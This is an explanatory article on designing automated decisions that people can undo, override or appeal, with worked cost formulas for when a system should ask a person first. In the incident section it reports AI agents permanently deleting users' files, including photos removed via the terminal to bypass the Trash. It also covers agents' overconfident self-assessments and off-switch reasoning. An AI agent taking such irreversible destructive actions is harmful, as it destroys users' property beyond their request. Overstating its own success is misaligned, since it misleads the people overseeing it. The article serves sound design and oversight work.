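# Automated decisions that people can undo or override, and when to ask a person first

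## Three ways to handle a decision the machine may get wrong

An automated decision is one that software makes by acting on a model's prediction, without a person choosing each time. The model is a program that has learned patterns from past data and applies them to new cases. For example, a spam filter predicts that a message is junk and deletes it, and a bank's software predicts that a borrower will default and refuses the loan. Some predictions will be wrong, and the system's designer determines in advance, knowingly or not, what happens when they are. The designer can let the system act alone, let it act in a way that someone can undo or override, or have it ask a person first.

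Each arrangement has drawbacks. A system that acts alone leaves its mistakes in place. Undo helps only if the earlier state can be restored and somebody notices the mistake in time. Asking first takes a person's time and attention, and the person may answer badly. Which drawbacks are worth accepting depends on the decision. The main examples here are three decisions: a smart thermostat sets the temperature of a room, a lender's model refuses a credit application, and an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and use other software to finish a task) cleans up a folder of someone's files.

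### Why any single prediction may be wrong

*Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning, advises engineers to treat a model as an unreliable component in which "every single prediction may be wrong." The advice applies to accurate models too. Learning algorithms find correlations and mostly cannot distinguish which of them reflect a cause, so an image model may label a dog a wolf because the dog is standing in snow. Models may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a driverless train may miss a child on the track if its detector's training data included no children. Some training data also lack the outcome that matters. A lender has repayment records only for the people it accepted, so it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

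A high accuracy figure is less reassuring than it seems. Engineers can reason statistically about steel axles because each one breaks largely independently of the others, but a model's mistakes tend to cluster. The chapter's example is an obstacle detector that is right 99.99 percent of the time and still fails consistently on wheelchair users. It would get that score if one person in ten thousand on the platform used a wheelchair and it missed every wheelchair user but nobody else.

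Running the model again does not help much, because most models give the same output for the same input. If a lender's model wrongly refuses an applicant on Monday, the applicant will be refused again on Tuesday with the same form. Models that learn from the same data also tend to share mistakes, so a second model is less useful as a check. Attackers can exploit consistent mistakes. The textbook describes a sticker on a station platform that a train's detector consistently mistakes for an obstacle, which prevents the train from leaving.

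### What a confidence score leaves open

Many models attach a confidence score to each prediction, so an obvious rule is to act when the score is high and ask a person when it is low. For this to work, the scores need to be calibrated, meaning that about 95 percent of predictions with a score of 95 percent are right. They also need to discriminate, meaning that wrong predictions tend to get lower scores than right ones. Even then, about one in twenty predictions with a score of 95 percent will be wrong, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone.

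AI agents have done poorly on both counts. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents running on three leading models of the time, then had the same model inspect each result and estimate the chance that it was correct. The average estimate was 73 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35 percent of the tasks; 77 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22 percent; and 61 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 27 percent.

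If the models were only overconfident, rescaling their scores would fix the problem. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical rescaling made GPT's estimates match its success rate almost exactly. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, and that order barely separated successes from failures. Given one success and one failure chosen at random, GPT's scores ranked the success higher about 58 percent of the time, Claude's 55 percent and Gemini's 51 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. After rescaling, GPT's scores would be near 35 percent on most tasks, so a threshold would send nearly all of the work to a person, or nearly none of it.

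All three models now have successors, and newer work on the scores is more encouraging. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) describes a way to train an agent's stated confidence on whether the whole task eventually succeeded. This training made even a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal, which a designer could use to decide whether the agent should continue, check its work or hand over to a person. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this ability predictability and treats it as one of the basic dimensions of reliability.

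Better scores still don't measure how much harm a mistake would do. A 95 percent chance of being right is enough for setting a room's temperature but far too low for deleting the only copy of a file. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic, so evaluators of systems that act on the outside world should also measure recoverability. A designer needs to know both how likely a mistake is and what it would take to recover from it.

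### Acting alone, acting reversibly and asking first

*Modes of Intelligent Interaction* (Hulten, 2018), a chapter of a guide to machine learning engineering, sorts systems by how a model's output reaches the user. A system can automate an action or prompt the user to see whether they want it. It can also organize or annotate the information the user sees and leave them to decide whether to act. Systems often combine these modes. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train that runs itself and prompts a human operator only when an obstacle has not moved away within twenty seconds. The modes differ in what Hulten calls forcefulness, which a video by Hulten (2019) recommends balancing against the quality of the predictions.

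Besides prediction quality, the Carnegie Mellon chapter considers how serious a wrong prediction would be, how often users are interrupted, and whether they have the ability and knowledge to decide. It favors automation when confidence is high, when mistakes are minor, or when the designer can limit the harm they do. Prompts suit cases where confidence is low or mistakes are serious, as long as the prompts are infrequent. Organizing and annotating work well when mistakes are common or when it is unclear how to act on a prediction.

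Asking first corresponds to "prompt" in Hulten's list. Acting alone and acting reversibly both fall under automation, although the difference between them can determine how much harm a mistake does. Two email programs may make the same prediction about spam, but if one deletes the message at once and the other keeps it in a folder for a month, only the second lets the owner get it back. Organizing and annotating leave the action to a person, as when a lender's software shows a risk score to a loan officer, who then decides.

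A single product can mix all of these. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes how users of Claude, the company's AI model, can set each kind of action to "always allow," "needs approval" or "block." A user can let the agent read a calendar without asking but require approval before it sends an invitation.

The textbook's name for acting reversibly is "undoable actions," and Kaestner and Vasilescu (2025), in the lecture slides *Planning for Mistakes*, divide the strategy into three parts:

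- **Automate only what people can undo.** A thermostat setting and a suggested slide layout both qualify, because the user can go back to the earlier one in a moment.
- **Make more actions undoable.** A designer can keep a document's history, or a shop that picks and ships clothes automatically can pay for returns.
- **Provide an appeal.** A platform whose software has blocked a seller as a bot can let the seller prove their identity to a human reviewer.

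The strategy does not work when the harm cannot be undone. After a train collision, an operator can pay to repair the structural damage but cannot bring back anyone who was killed.

### Undo, compensation, override and appeal

In that strategy, "undoable" covers remedies that require different people to act at different times. A designer who confuses them may build an appeals process where the user needed an undo button, or promise that users can undo a decision when they can only get a refund.

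| Term | What it does | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Restores the state before the action, fully or nearly so | The user, a member of staff or the system | After the action |
| Compensating action | Makes good some of the harm when the old state cannot return, for example through a refund | Usually the organization that runs the system | After the action |
| Override | Replaces the system's decision with a person's own | A user or member of staff with control over the system | Before the decision takes effect, or while it does |
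| Appeal | Asks someone to reconsider a decision | The person affected asks, and a reviewer decides | After the decision |

One event can involve several of these. Someone who turns a thermostat back up overrides its decision, and undoes its effect once the room returns to its old temperature. An appeal changes nothing by itself. If the reviewer agrees with a refused applicant, the lender still has to grant the loan, or compensate the applicant if the loan no longer helps. The European Union's AI Act makes some of the same distinctions. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and a separate clause covers their power to stop the system.

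There is also a limited time, called the reversal window, in which someone can undo a mistake without too much expense, effort or harm. This window may close long before anyone notices the mistake.

Asking means referring a decision to a person before the system acts, to get either permission or information the system lacks. Engineers use the term "deferral" for a rule by which a model leaves a case to a person. They can write the rule by hand or train a model to apply it. The person who then decides is called the reviewer, as is someone who hears an appeal.

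Human reviewers can also fail. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users of its programming agent who "stop paying close attention to what they're approving," and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts. Having a person in the process is therefore little evidence of meaningful review, which requires a reviewer with the authority, information, training and time to change the outcome.

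### A thermostat, a loan and a folder

The easy case is a thermostat that predicts what temperature the occupants want and sets it. If it gets the temperature wrong, anyone in the room will feel it fairly soon and can correct it with one turn of the dial. The mistake causes brief discomfort and wastes a little energy. Asking before every adjustment would annoy people more than most of the mistakes do. The design gets harder when nobody is home to notice a mistake, or when the thermostat returns to its own setting an hour after someone has changed it.

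In the credit case, a lender's model predicts whether an applicant will repay, and the software refuses the application. The applicant doesn't operate the system and cannot adjust it or see the prediction, and may not know that a model was involved. The lender can change the refusal to an approval in its records at any time, but by then the applicant may have lost the apartment to another buyer or taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. A loan officer can override the model's recommendation before the decision goes out, and the applicant can appeal afterwards. Without either safeguard, a wrongful refusal will probably go unnoticed, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.

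In the third case, a user asks an AI agent to clean up a folder, and the agent sorts, renames and deletes files. The user can easily move a file back, but whether a deleted file can be recovered depends on how the agent deleted it and where copies exist. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records venture capitalist Nick Davidov's account that, in February 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos while organizing a desktop.

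According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent first asked Davidov for permission to delete what it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. The request apparently contained the same mistake as the deletion, so he could not catch it from the question.

Ordinary undo also failed, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The agent deleted the photos, more than 15,000 of them, through the terminal, which bypassed the Trash folder, and standard recovery tools did not work. Apple's support staff then helped Davidov get the files back through iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage. Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* says that users have 30 days to recover a deleted file there and cannot recover one they have permanently removed.

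In a similar case that autumn, a Claude agent asked to renumber pages deleted a current syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Tom's Hardware reported the deletion on November 6, 2026, in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Dropbox, another storage service, still had the files. In both cases, recovery depended on a storage service and not on any undo function in the agent.

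Irreversible actions are a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool such as a command or a message. About 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and the sample covers only one company's customers. If a designer could reliably identify irreversible actions, the agent would need to ask a person about fewer than one action in a hundred for that reason.

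### The order of the work

Before designing the questions, the designer works out whether the old state can be restored, how soon someone would notice a mistake, and how much work and money the reversal would take. If an action can be undone quickly and easily, there may be no need to ask a person first. The designer then compares the expected loss from acting with the expected loss from asking for each kind of action, using estimates of how often the system and the reviewer go wrong.

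Next, the designer checks the law, which may require a person's involvement or a route of appeal regardless of how the comparison comes out. The designer then builds the mechanism, which could be a version history, an override control, a question to the user or an appeals desk. Final testing should include deliberate mistakes, to check whether people notice them before it is too late to reverse them and whether the undo restores the files.

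## Judging how far a decision can be reversed

One system usually makes many types of decision, and some are much easier to reverse than others. An agent that cleans up a folder renames files, moves them and deletes them, and each of these leaves the owner in a different position after a mistake. A designer therefore has to judge each type of decision separately, which takes six questions:

1. What changes in the world? The answer includes effects outside the system's own records, such as a house sale that falls through.
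2. Who learns of the decision? People who have read a message may act on it, and nobody can make them forget it.
3. Who would notice a mistake? According to *Planning for Mistakes*, software can rarely detect a wrong prediction directly, because a program that could do so might not need the prediction. Designers rely on indirect signals, such as a user's reaction or a separate measurement of the outcome.
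4. How long is the reversal window? It closes at the first event that makes reversal impossible or too costly, such as a storage service purging a deleted file.
5. What does reversal cost, and who has the power to do it?
6. What harm remains afterwards?

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three strict conditions for full restoration after an AI agent has acted. Someone must have recorded the earlier state completely, whoever is going to restore it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. An audit log may meet only the first condition.

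One scheme sorts actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable at a known and limited cost, hard to recover, and irreversible. Its software treats any action it does not recognize as irreversible until someone has examined it.

Canada's federal government, by contrast, gives missing answers the lowest risk score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, sorts decisions into four levels, from those whose impacts are "reversible and brief" to those whose impacts are "irreversible and perpetual." A person must make the final decision at the upper two levels. Departments find their level with the secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), a questionnaire that has 65 risk questions and covers the reversibility and duration of the decision. A department that does not know an answer is supposed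 to pick the option with the lowest score, so one that has never checked whether its decisions are reversible can get a lower risk score than one that has checked and found that they are not. Treating unknown actions as irreversible is safer, although people will have to answer more questions.

The types of decision also need to be narrow. Waghmare and Sufi found that the effects of closing a browser tab varied. When they reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor was gone in all three. If one of the six questions has two answers, the designer is probably looking at two types of decision.

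### Putting numbers on the answers

Four quantities summarize the answers for a given type of decision:

- **d** is the chance that someone notices a mistake and reverses it within the reversal window.
- **h** is the harm done before the reversal, including any that remains after it.
- **u** is the cost of reversing, including staff time and any refund or other compensating action.
- **H** is the harm if nobody ever reverses the mistake.

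The last three need a common unit, usually money. All four describe what happens after the system makes a mistake. The designer considers how often it makes mistakes separately, when comparing letting the system act with having it ask a person first.

Logs alone are not enough to estimate d, because they show the mistakes people reversed but not the ones nobody noticed. Suppose a system made 10,000 decisions last year, and the log shows that people reversed 60 mistakes in time. An auditor checks 500 randomly chosen decisions and finds 10 mistakes, which suggests about 200 over the year. The estimate of d is then 60 divided by 200, or 0.3. Because the audit was small, the true number of mistakes could plausibly be between about 100 and 365, which puts d between about 0.16 and 0.6. This range is wide, but it is more useful than assuming that people reversed every mistake, which would put d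 at 1.

The log should also record why someone reversed a decision. A person may turn up the heating because the thermostat chose badly or because they have just come in from the rain.

To estimate h, the designer takes the time between the action and its reversal from the log and estimates how much harm builds up in that time. The designer can work out u from support tickets, staff hours and refunds. H is the hardest to estimate, because most mistakes that were never reversed were never noticed. Complaints help only a little, since few people complain or appeal. An auditor can contact the people affected by the mistakes in the sample and find out what happened to them.

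Averages for H can mislead when a few mistakes cause most of the harm. If an agent wrongly deletes 99 files worth $1 each and one worth $50,000, the average loss is about $501 per file. An audit that missed the valuable file would give an average of $1. For actions like this, the designer should also estimate the worst plausible case.

All of this depends on the organization keeping the records. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive*, a November 2024 proposal to amend the Canadian rules, would have departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and cases where a person overrode the system. Those records would supply much of the data for d, h and u.

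### Applying the questions to the thermostat, the loan and the folder

| Decision | d | h | u | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat setting, with someone at home | High, because the occupants feel the mistake within minutes | Brief discomfort | One turn of the dial | Longer discomfort and wasted energy |
| Credit refusal | Low, because the applicant cannot see the prediction | Worry, delay and perhaps a costlier loan elsewhere | Staff time for a second review | The loss of the house |
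| File moved to the trash | Fairly high until the trash is emptied | Time spent looking for the file | A few clicks | The loss of the file |
| File deleted permanently | Close to zero without a backup | Time spent without the file | The work of restoring a backup, if there is one | The loss of the file |

The answers for the thermostat change when the house is empty. Nobody is there to feel the cold, so d falls, and in winter H could include burst pipes. The designer should treat settings for an empty house as a separate type of decision.

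In the credit case, the seller of the house sets the reversal window. Suppose the seller will wait 14 days for the buyer's financing and the lender takes 30 days to reconsider a refusal. The lender may then approve the loan on day 30 and log a successful reversal, even though the house has already gone to someone else. To estimate d correctly, the lender has to compare the date of each reversal with the date by which the applicant needed the money.

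The two ways of removing a file have the same H, because a lost file is worth the same however the agent removed it. They differ mainly in d, because the trash gives the owner days or weeks to notice that something is missing, which is often long enough.

### Changing the record is only part of reversing a decision

The lender's approval on day 30 corrects its database but does not get the applicant the house. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the same distinction for software: restoring an old file on a programmer's computer "does not retract a release" that customers have already received. It recommends describing an undo by its consequences as well as by the command that performs it. For the lender, this would mean stating whether the applicant can still buy the house.

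The EU AI Act treats some harms as hard to reverse, whatever the technology allows. *Article 7* lets the European Commission add uses to the Act's list of high-risk systems, and one criterion is how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. Under the wording in myctrl.tools' *Article 7.2(i)*, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. A loan refusal that discriminated against the applicant would probably fall under this rule even if the lender corrected it the next day.

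Designers also forget that other people may build on a decision before anyone reverses it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a file that an agent edited and a second person then edited further. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed the agent's mistake, but in every trial it also erased the second person's work. A method that merged the versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

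In a similar test with a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a designer who compared only those two states would have missed the damage. Reversing a loan approval can also hurt third parties, such as a seller who has already turned away other buyers.

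### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Keeping a deleted file in the trash uses some storage but lets the owner put off the final decision until they know more. Economists call the benefit of such a delay quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to Claude Henry, who published on it the same year. In the standard example, a developer who waits to build on wild land can still build later, but cannot restore the land after building.

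The same reasoning applies to files. Suppose a company pays $20 a month to store the files of a finished project. There is a 10 percent chance that the client will need them next month, and the client will say at the end of this month whether it will. If the client needs the files and the company has already deleted them, the company will have to spend $300 to recreate them. After next month nobody will need them.

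| Choice | Cost if the client needs the files (10%) | Cost if not (90%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | $300 | $0 | $30 |
| Keep for both months | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Keep for one month, then decide | $40 | $20 | $22 |

If the company had to decide today, it should delete the files, because the expected cost is $30 for deleting them and $40 for keeping them. But if it keeps the files this month and waits for the client's answer, the expected cost of keeping them falls to $22. The answer is therefore worth $18 to a company that keeps the files, which is enough to make keeping them the better choice.

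Waiting is not always better. If storage cost $30 a month, keeping the files for one month and then deciding would cost $33 on average, so the company should delete them now. Waiting also helps only if the company can get the information without doing anything irreversible. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information "would arrive with time independently of the development decision itself."

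This assumption often fails in lending. Only accepted applicants leave repayment records, so a lender that refuses people while waiting for better evidence about similar borrowers will not get that evidence from its refusals. The lender may learn more by making a small number of carefully limited loans than by continuing to refuse these applicants.

Doing nothing can also be unsafe. A thermostat that leaves the heating off during a hard frost can cause more damage than one that overheats the house. A lender that leaves an application pending until the seller's deadline has passed has in effect refused it. The designer should therefore ask the six questions about waiting too, especially if the system's fallback is to do nothing until a person answers.

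### How often agents do something irreversible

The largest count comes from Anthropic, which sampled nearly a million tool calls and found that 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. The company drew the calls at random from the traffic that customers' own software sends to its models. Claude classified each call from its context, including the instructions and the conversation up to that point. Anthropic's researchers checked the classifications against internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from reading the customers' calls.

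The sample probably understates the share in other kinds of work. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people usually keep old versions of their files. Long programming tasks with many repeated edits also count heavily because each call is counted separately. Some calls came from tests rather than real work, and Claude could not reliably tell the two apart.

Waghmare and Sufi got a much higher figure by counting the tools that agents can use. They labeled 115 of 536 tools, or 21 percent, irreversible. This is compatible with the lower figure, since an agent may have a tool for sending email and use it once in several hundred calls. The labels are also open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, 75 stayed the same, 67 moved toward irreversible and 6 moved toward reversible. Many of the differences depended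 on whether an outsider might have seen what the tool changed and who could reverse it.

If 0.8 percent of calls are irreversible and these occur at random, about 55 percent of 100-call tasks would contain at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of task, which would make the share smaller.

Counting call by call can also miss irreversible effects that several calls produce together. Anthropic could not link the calls into whole sessions, so Claude judged each one without seeing what followed. Suppose a program keeps ten earlier versions of a document and an agent saves eleven small edits. The user could undo each edit right after the agent saved it, but the eleventh save removes the original from the history. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an irreversible step early in a task limits the corrections available later, so the harm from a mistaken step includes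 everything that follows from it.

Researchers have proposed several ways to judge how reversible a whole task is. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, based on the tools it involves. Because the ratio is based on the tools, the designer can calculate it before the task starts, but it does not change if the agent deletes a backup along the way. *POLAR* (2026) describes a calculation that accounts for the current state. An action keeps its full score if it has an exact inverse, loses part of it if somebody can only compensate for the action, and gets zero if it has outside effects. An action that can be reversed only within some limit scores zero once that limit no longer holds. The method then reports the cumulative loss for the whole sequence of actions.

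Waghmare and Sufi built a simpler check that records whether the agent has read any data during the session. If it has, the check treats a later request to an unapproved web address as irreversible, because the request could carry the data to an outsider. They tried it on recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 runs in which they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have paused 18 of those actions for approval, and the session check would have paused all 29. It would have caught the additional 11 because it treats fetching a web page as a possible leak, although their catalog lists fetching on its own as having no effect. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the session check would have raised the number of approval requests from 1,895 to 1,904.

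## Calculating when to act and when to ask

With estimates of d, h, u and H, a designer can compare the expected loss from letting a system act with the expected loss from asking a person first. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) describes such a comparison for LookOut, a calendar assistant built at Microsoft Research. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the chance that the user would want to schedule an appointment or check the calendar. Depending on that chance, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. According to Mutlu's course slides, *AI as Design Material*, LookOut never shipped, but Google Calendar and Gmail now detect events in email in much the same way.

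### From four outcomes to two thresholds

Suppose first that LookOut cannot ask. It either opens the calendar or does nothing, and the user either wants the calendar or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. The numbers below are invented, and the last row is used later.

| What LookOut does | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
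|---|---|---|
| Opens the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Asks | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Let g be the chance that the user wants the calendar. The expected utility of opening it is g × 1 + (1 − g) × 0, or simply g. The expected utility of doing nothing is g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × 1, or 1 − 0.5g. The two are equal when g is about 0.67, so LookOut should open the calendar above that threshold and do nothing below it. For any four utilities, the threshold is:

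threshold = loss from an unwanted action ÷ (loss from an unwanted action + gain from a wanted one)

Here an unwanted calendar loses 1 compared with doing nothing, and a wanted one gains 0.5, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 1.5.

If LookOut can also ask the user, it needs two thresholds instead of one. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted calendar, but a user who wants the calendar would rather have it at once. In the example, asking is worth 0.8 whether or not the user wants the calendar. That makes asking better than doing nothing when g is above 0.4, and better than acting when g is below 0.8. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 0.4, ask between 0.4 and 0.8, and act above 0.8.

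The middle range disappears if the user finds questions too disruptive. If asking were worth only 0.6, for example, LookOut should never ask, because the better of acting and doing nothing is always worth at least 0.67.

The thresholds also depend on the situation. When the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar does more harm, so LookOut should require a higher probability before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse. If that lowered the value of wrongly doing nothing from 0.5 to 0.2, LookOut should start asking at 0.25 instead of 0.4. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

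Horvitz also looked for ways to make wrong guesses easier to fix. If LookOut could not work out the exact day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the most likely week, so the user had less to correct than if it had guessed a day.

### Adding undo to the calculation

In Horvitz's version, the cost of correcting a mistake is part of the utility of an unwanted action. For decisions that are harder to reverse, it helps to separate that cost into its parts, because the designer may be able to change some of them. Let p be the chance that the decision is wrong if the system acts alone, r the chance that it is wrong after a person has reviewed it, and c the cost of asking, which includes the person's time and the delay. Then:

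cost of acting = p × [d(h + u) + (1 − d)H]

cost of asking = c + r × [d(h + u) + (1 − d)H]

The part in square brackets is the average cost of a mistake. Someone reverses a share d of the mistakes in time, and each of those costs h + u. Each of the others costs H. Asking is cheaper when c is less than (p − r) times the average cost of a mistake.

A hypothetical lender uses a model to decide which credit applications to refuse. Five percent of its refusals are wrong, and 3 percent would still be wrong if a loan officer checked them first. Each check costs $40. If the lender reverses a wrong refusal, the worry and delay beforehand are valued at $300, and the reversal costs another $60. If the lender never reverses it, the harm is valued at $3,000. The appeals process at first catches one wrong refusal in ten, then half after the lender improves it.

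| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a mistake | $2,736 | $1,680 |
| Cost of acting, per refusal | $136.80 | $84.00 |
| Cost of asking, per refusal | $122.10 | $90.40 |
| Cheaper choice | Ask | Act |

The lender should have a loan officer check each refusal if the appeals process is poor, but let the model act without a check if the process is the better one. In that case, a check would cost $40 and prevent only $33.60 of harm. The better process also lowers the cost of the best choice from $122.10 to $84 per refusal, so it is worth adopting if it adds less than about $38 per refusal, including the staff time spent on appeals that fail.

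The better choice changes when d is about 0.38. The small audit described earlier could only place d between about 0.16 and 0.6, so an audit of that size would not show which choice is better. At either end of that range, the wrong choice would cost the lender about $12 per refusal. If the lender refuses thousands of people a year, a larger audit would probably pay for itself.

The result is even more sensitive to r. With the poor appeals process, the check would no longer be worth $40 if loan officers got 3.6 percent of the refusals wrong instead of 3 percent. A designer who assumes, without measuring, that reviewers are better than the model has largely assumed that the check is worthwhile.

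It also matters whose losses the lender counts. Most of the $3,000 falls on the applicant. Suppose the lender counted only its own losses, which are $400 in lost profit from a wrongful refusal that it never reverses and $60 for reversing one. With the poor appeals process, a check would then save the lender about $7 per refusal, so it would never spend $40 on one, even though the applicant has more to lose.

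The formula assumes that mistakes are equally easy to reverse whether or not a person has reviewed the decision. This may be too optimistic, since an applicant who hears that a loan officer has already checked the file may see little point in appealing. If so, the designer should use a lower d in the second formula.

The same calculation works for files. Suppose an agent is wrong about 1 percent of the files it would remove, the owner would be wrong about 0.2 percent, and each question costs the owner 50 cents of attention. A lost file costs $500. If the agent deletes files permanently and there is no backup, asking saves $4 per file on average, which is more than the question costs, so the agent should ask. If it moves them to the trash, where the owner finds nine in ten of the wrongly removed files at a cost of about $2 each, asking saves only about 41 cents, so the agent should go ahead.

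### What a question is worth

Asking can also be seen as accepting a delay in exchange for information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that is designed to do what is good for a person but is uncertain whether a particular action would be. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off. The researchers wanted to know when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch working, but the same calculation gives the value of asking a person first.

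Let U be the gain from the action compared with doing nothing. U is negative if the action does harm. A perfectly reliable person allows the action only when U is positive, so before subtracting the cost of the question:

value of asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The first term is what the robot achieves by asking. The second is the best it can do alone, which is to act if the action is good on average and otherwise do nothing.

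Suppose U is +10 with a chance of 0.8 and −30 with a chance of 0.2. Acting without asking gains 8 − 6 = 2 on average. If the robot asks, the person stops the harmful action, and the average gain is 8. Asking therefore adds 6, so the robot should ask if the burden of the question is less than 6. If an undo function reduces the loss from 30 to 5, acting without asking gains 8 − 1 = 7 on average. Asking still gains 8, so it adds only 1.

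A question has value only if the answer might change what the system does. In this example, the answer changes the action one time in five, each time preventing a loss of 30 if the action can't be undone or 5 if it can. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by asking, because the answer would not change what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn designers that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will not be much use.

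### When the person answers wrongly

Real people sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. If the person in the example is wrong 10 percent of the time about both good and bad actions, the value of asking falls from 6 to 4.6 without undo, and from 1 to 0.1 with it. If the person is wrong 20 percent of the time, asking is still worth 3.2 without undo. With undo, asking is worse than acting by 0.8, even if the interruption does no harm, because the good actions the person stops are worth more than the small losses the person prevents.

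A reviewer therefore has to be more accurate to be worth asking when a decision can be undone. Asking this person helps if they are right more than about 89 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent when the decision can't be undone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general result for a robot whose uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ²:

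value of asking = σ² × (how strongly the person's approval responds to U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot)

The response is how much the chance of approval rises, on average, for each unit increase in U. Asking is worth more when the robot is unsure and the person can tell good actions from bad ones, and less when the robot has a strong reason to expect one answer and the person often gives the other. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer an off switch, because the car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler's use of the switch would have little to do with how well the car was driving.

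In their model of human error, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake and rarely approve something very harmful. This is fairly generous, because a reviewer with approval fatigue may approve a very harmful request if it looks much like the hundred harmless ones before it.

A system could guard against mistaken answers by asking again, but this helps only up to a point. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) analyze a robot that asks a person to confirm an order before carrying it out. If the person doesn't confirm, they have to start over, which takes time. With the discount for delay in their example, the researchers' formula gives no confirmations when the person makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, one at 10 percent and two at 30 percent. At 50 percent it again gives none, because the answers are then no better than coin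 tosses.

### A robot that can repair, ask or check its sensors

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applied the calculation to a simulated robot arm that had just failed at a task, for example by dropping an object. The robot could try the repair that matched its own diagnosis, or first ask a person what had gone wrong. The study counted a correct repair as one retry and a wrong repair as equivalent to 11 retries, because the robot also had to undo it and start over. A script supplied the person's answers, of which 80 percent named the true cause, 15 percent were unhelpful and 5 percent named a wrong cause.

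Let a be the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right. Acting on it costs 11 − 10a on average. If a question costs 3, asking costs 6 − 1.5a, including the chance that the answer is unhelpful or wrong. A robot that is right 40 percent of the time should therefore ask, since acting would cost 7 and asking 5.4. One that is right 80 percent of the time should act, at a cost of 3 compared with 4.8. The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a question:

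| Cost of a question | Ask if the robot's diagnosis is right less often than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | Never ask |

Making repairs easier to undo has a similar effect. With the cost of a question at 3, lowering the total cost of a wrong repair from 11 to 5 would reduce the threshold from 59 percent to about 6 percent.

Pathak and Krishna then gave the choice to six openly available models that take both images and text. They looked most closely at two, Qwen2.5-VL and Cosmos-Reason2, which diagnosed dropped objects correctly about 32 percent of the time. At that accuracy, a robot should ask as long as the penalty for a question is less than about 5.3. None of the six models adjusted to the penalty this way. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, even when the penalty was 10. Llama-3.2 asked in only 19 to 29 percent of cases, even when it was 1.

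A designer could not have used the models' stated confidence to set the threshold either. Qwen2.5-VL's was 50 out of 100 for every dropped object, and Cosmos-Reason2's was always 100. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs.

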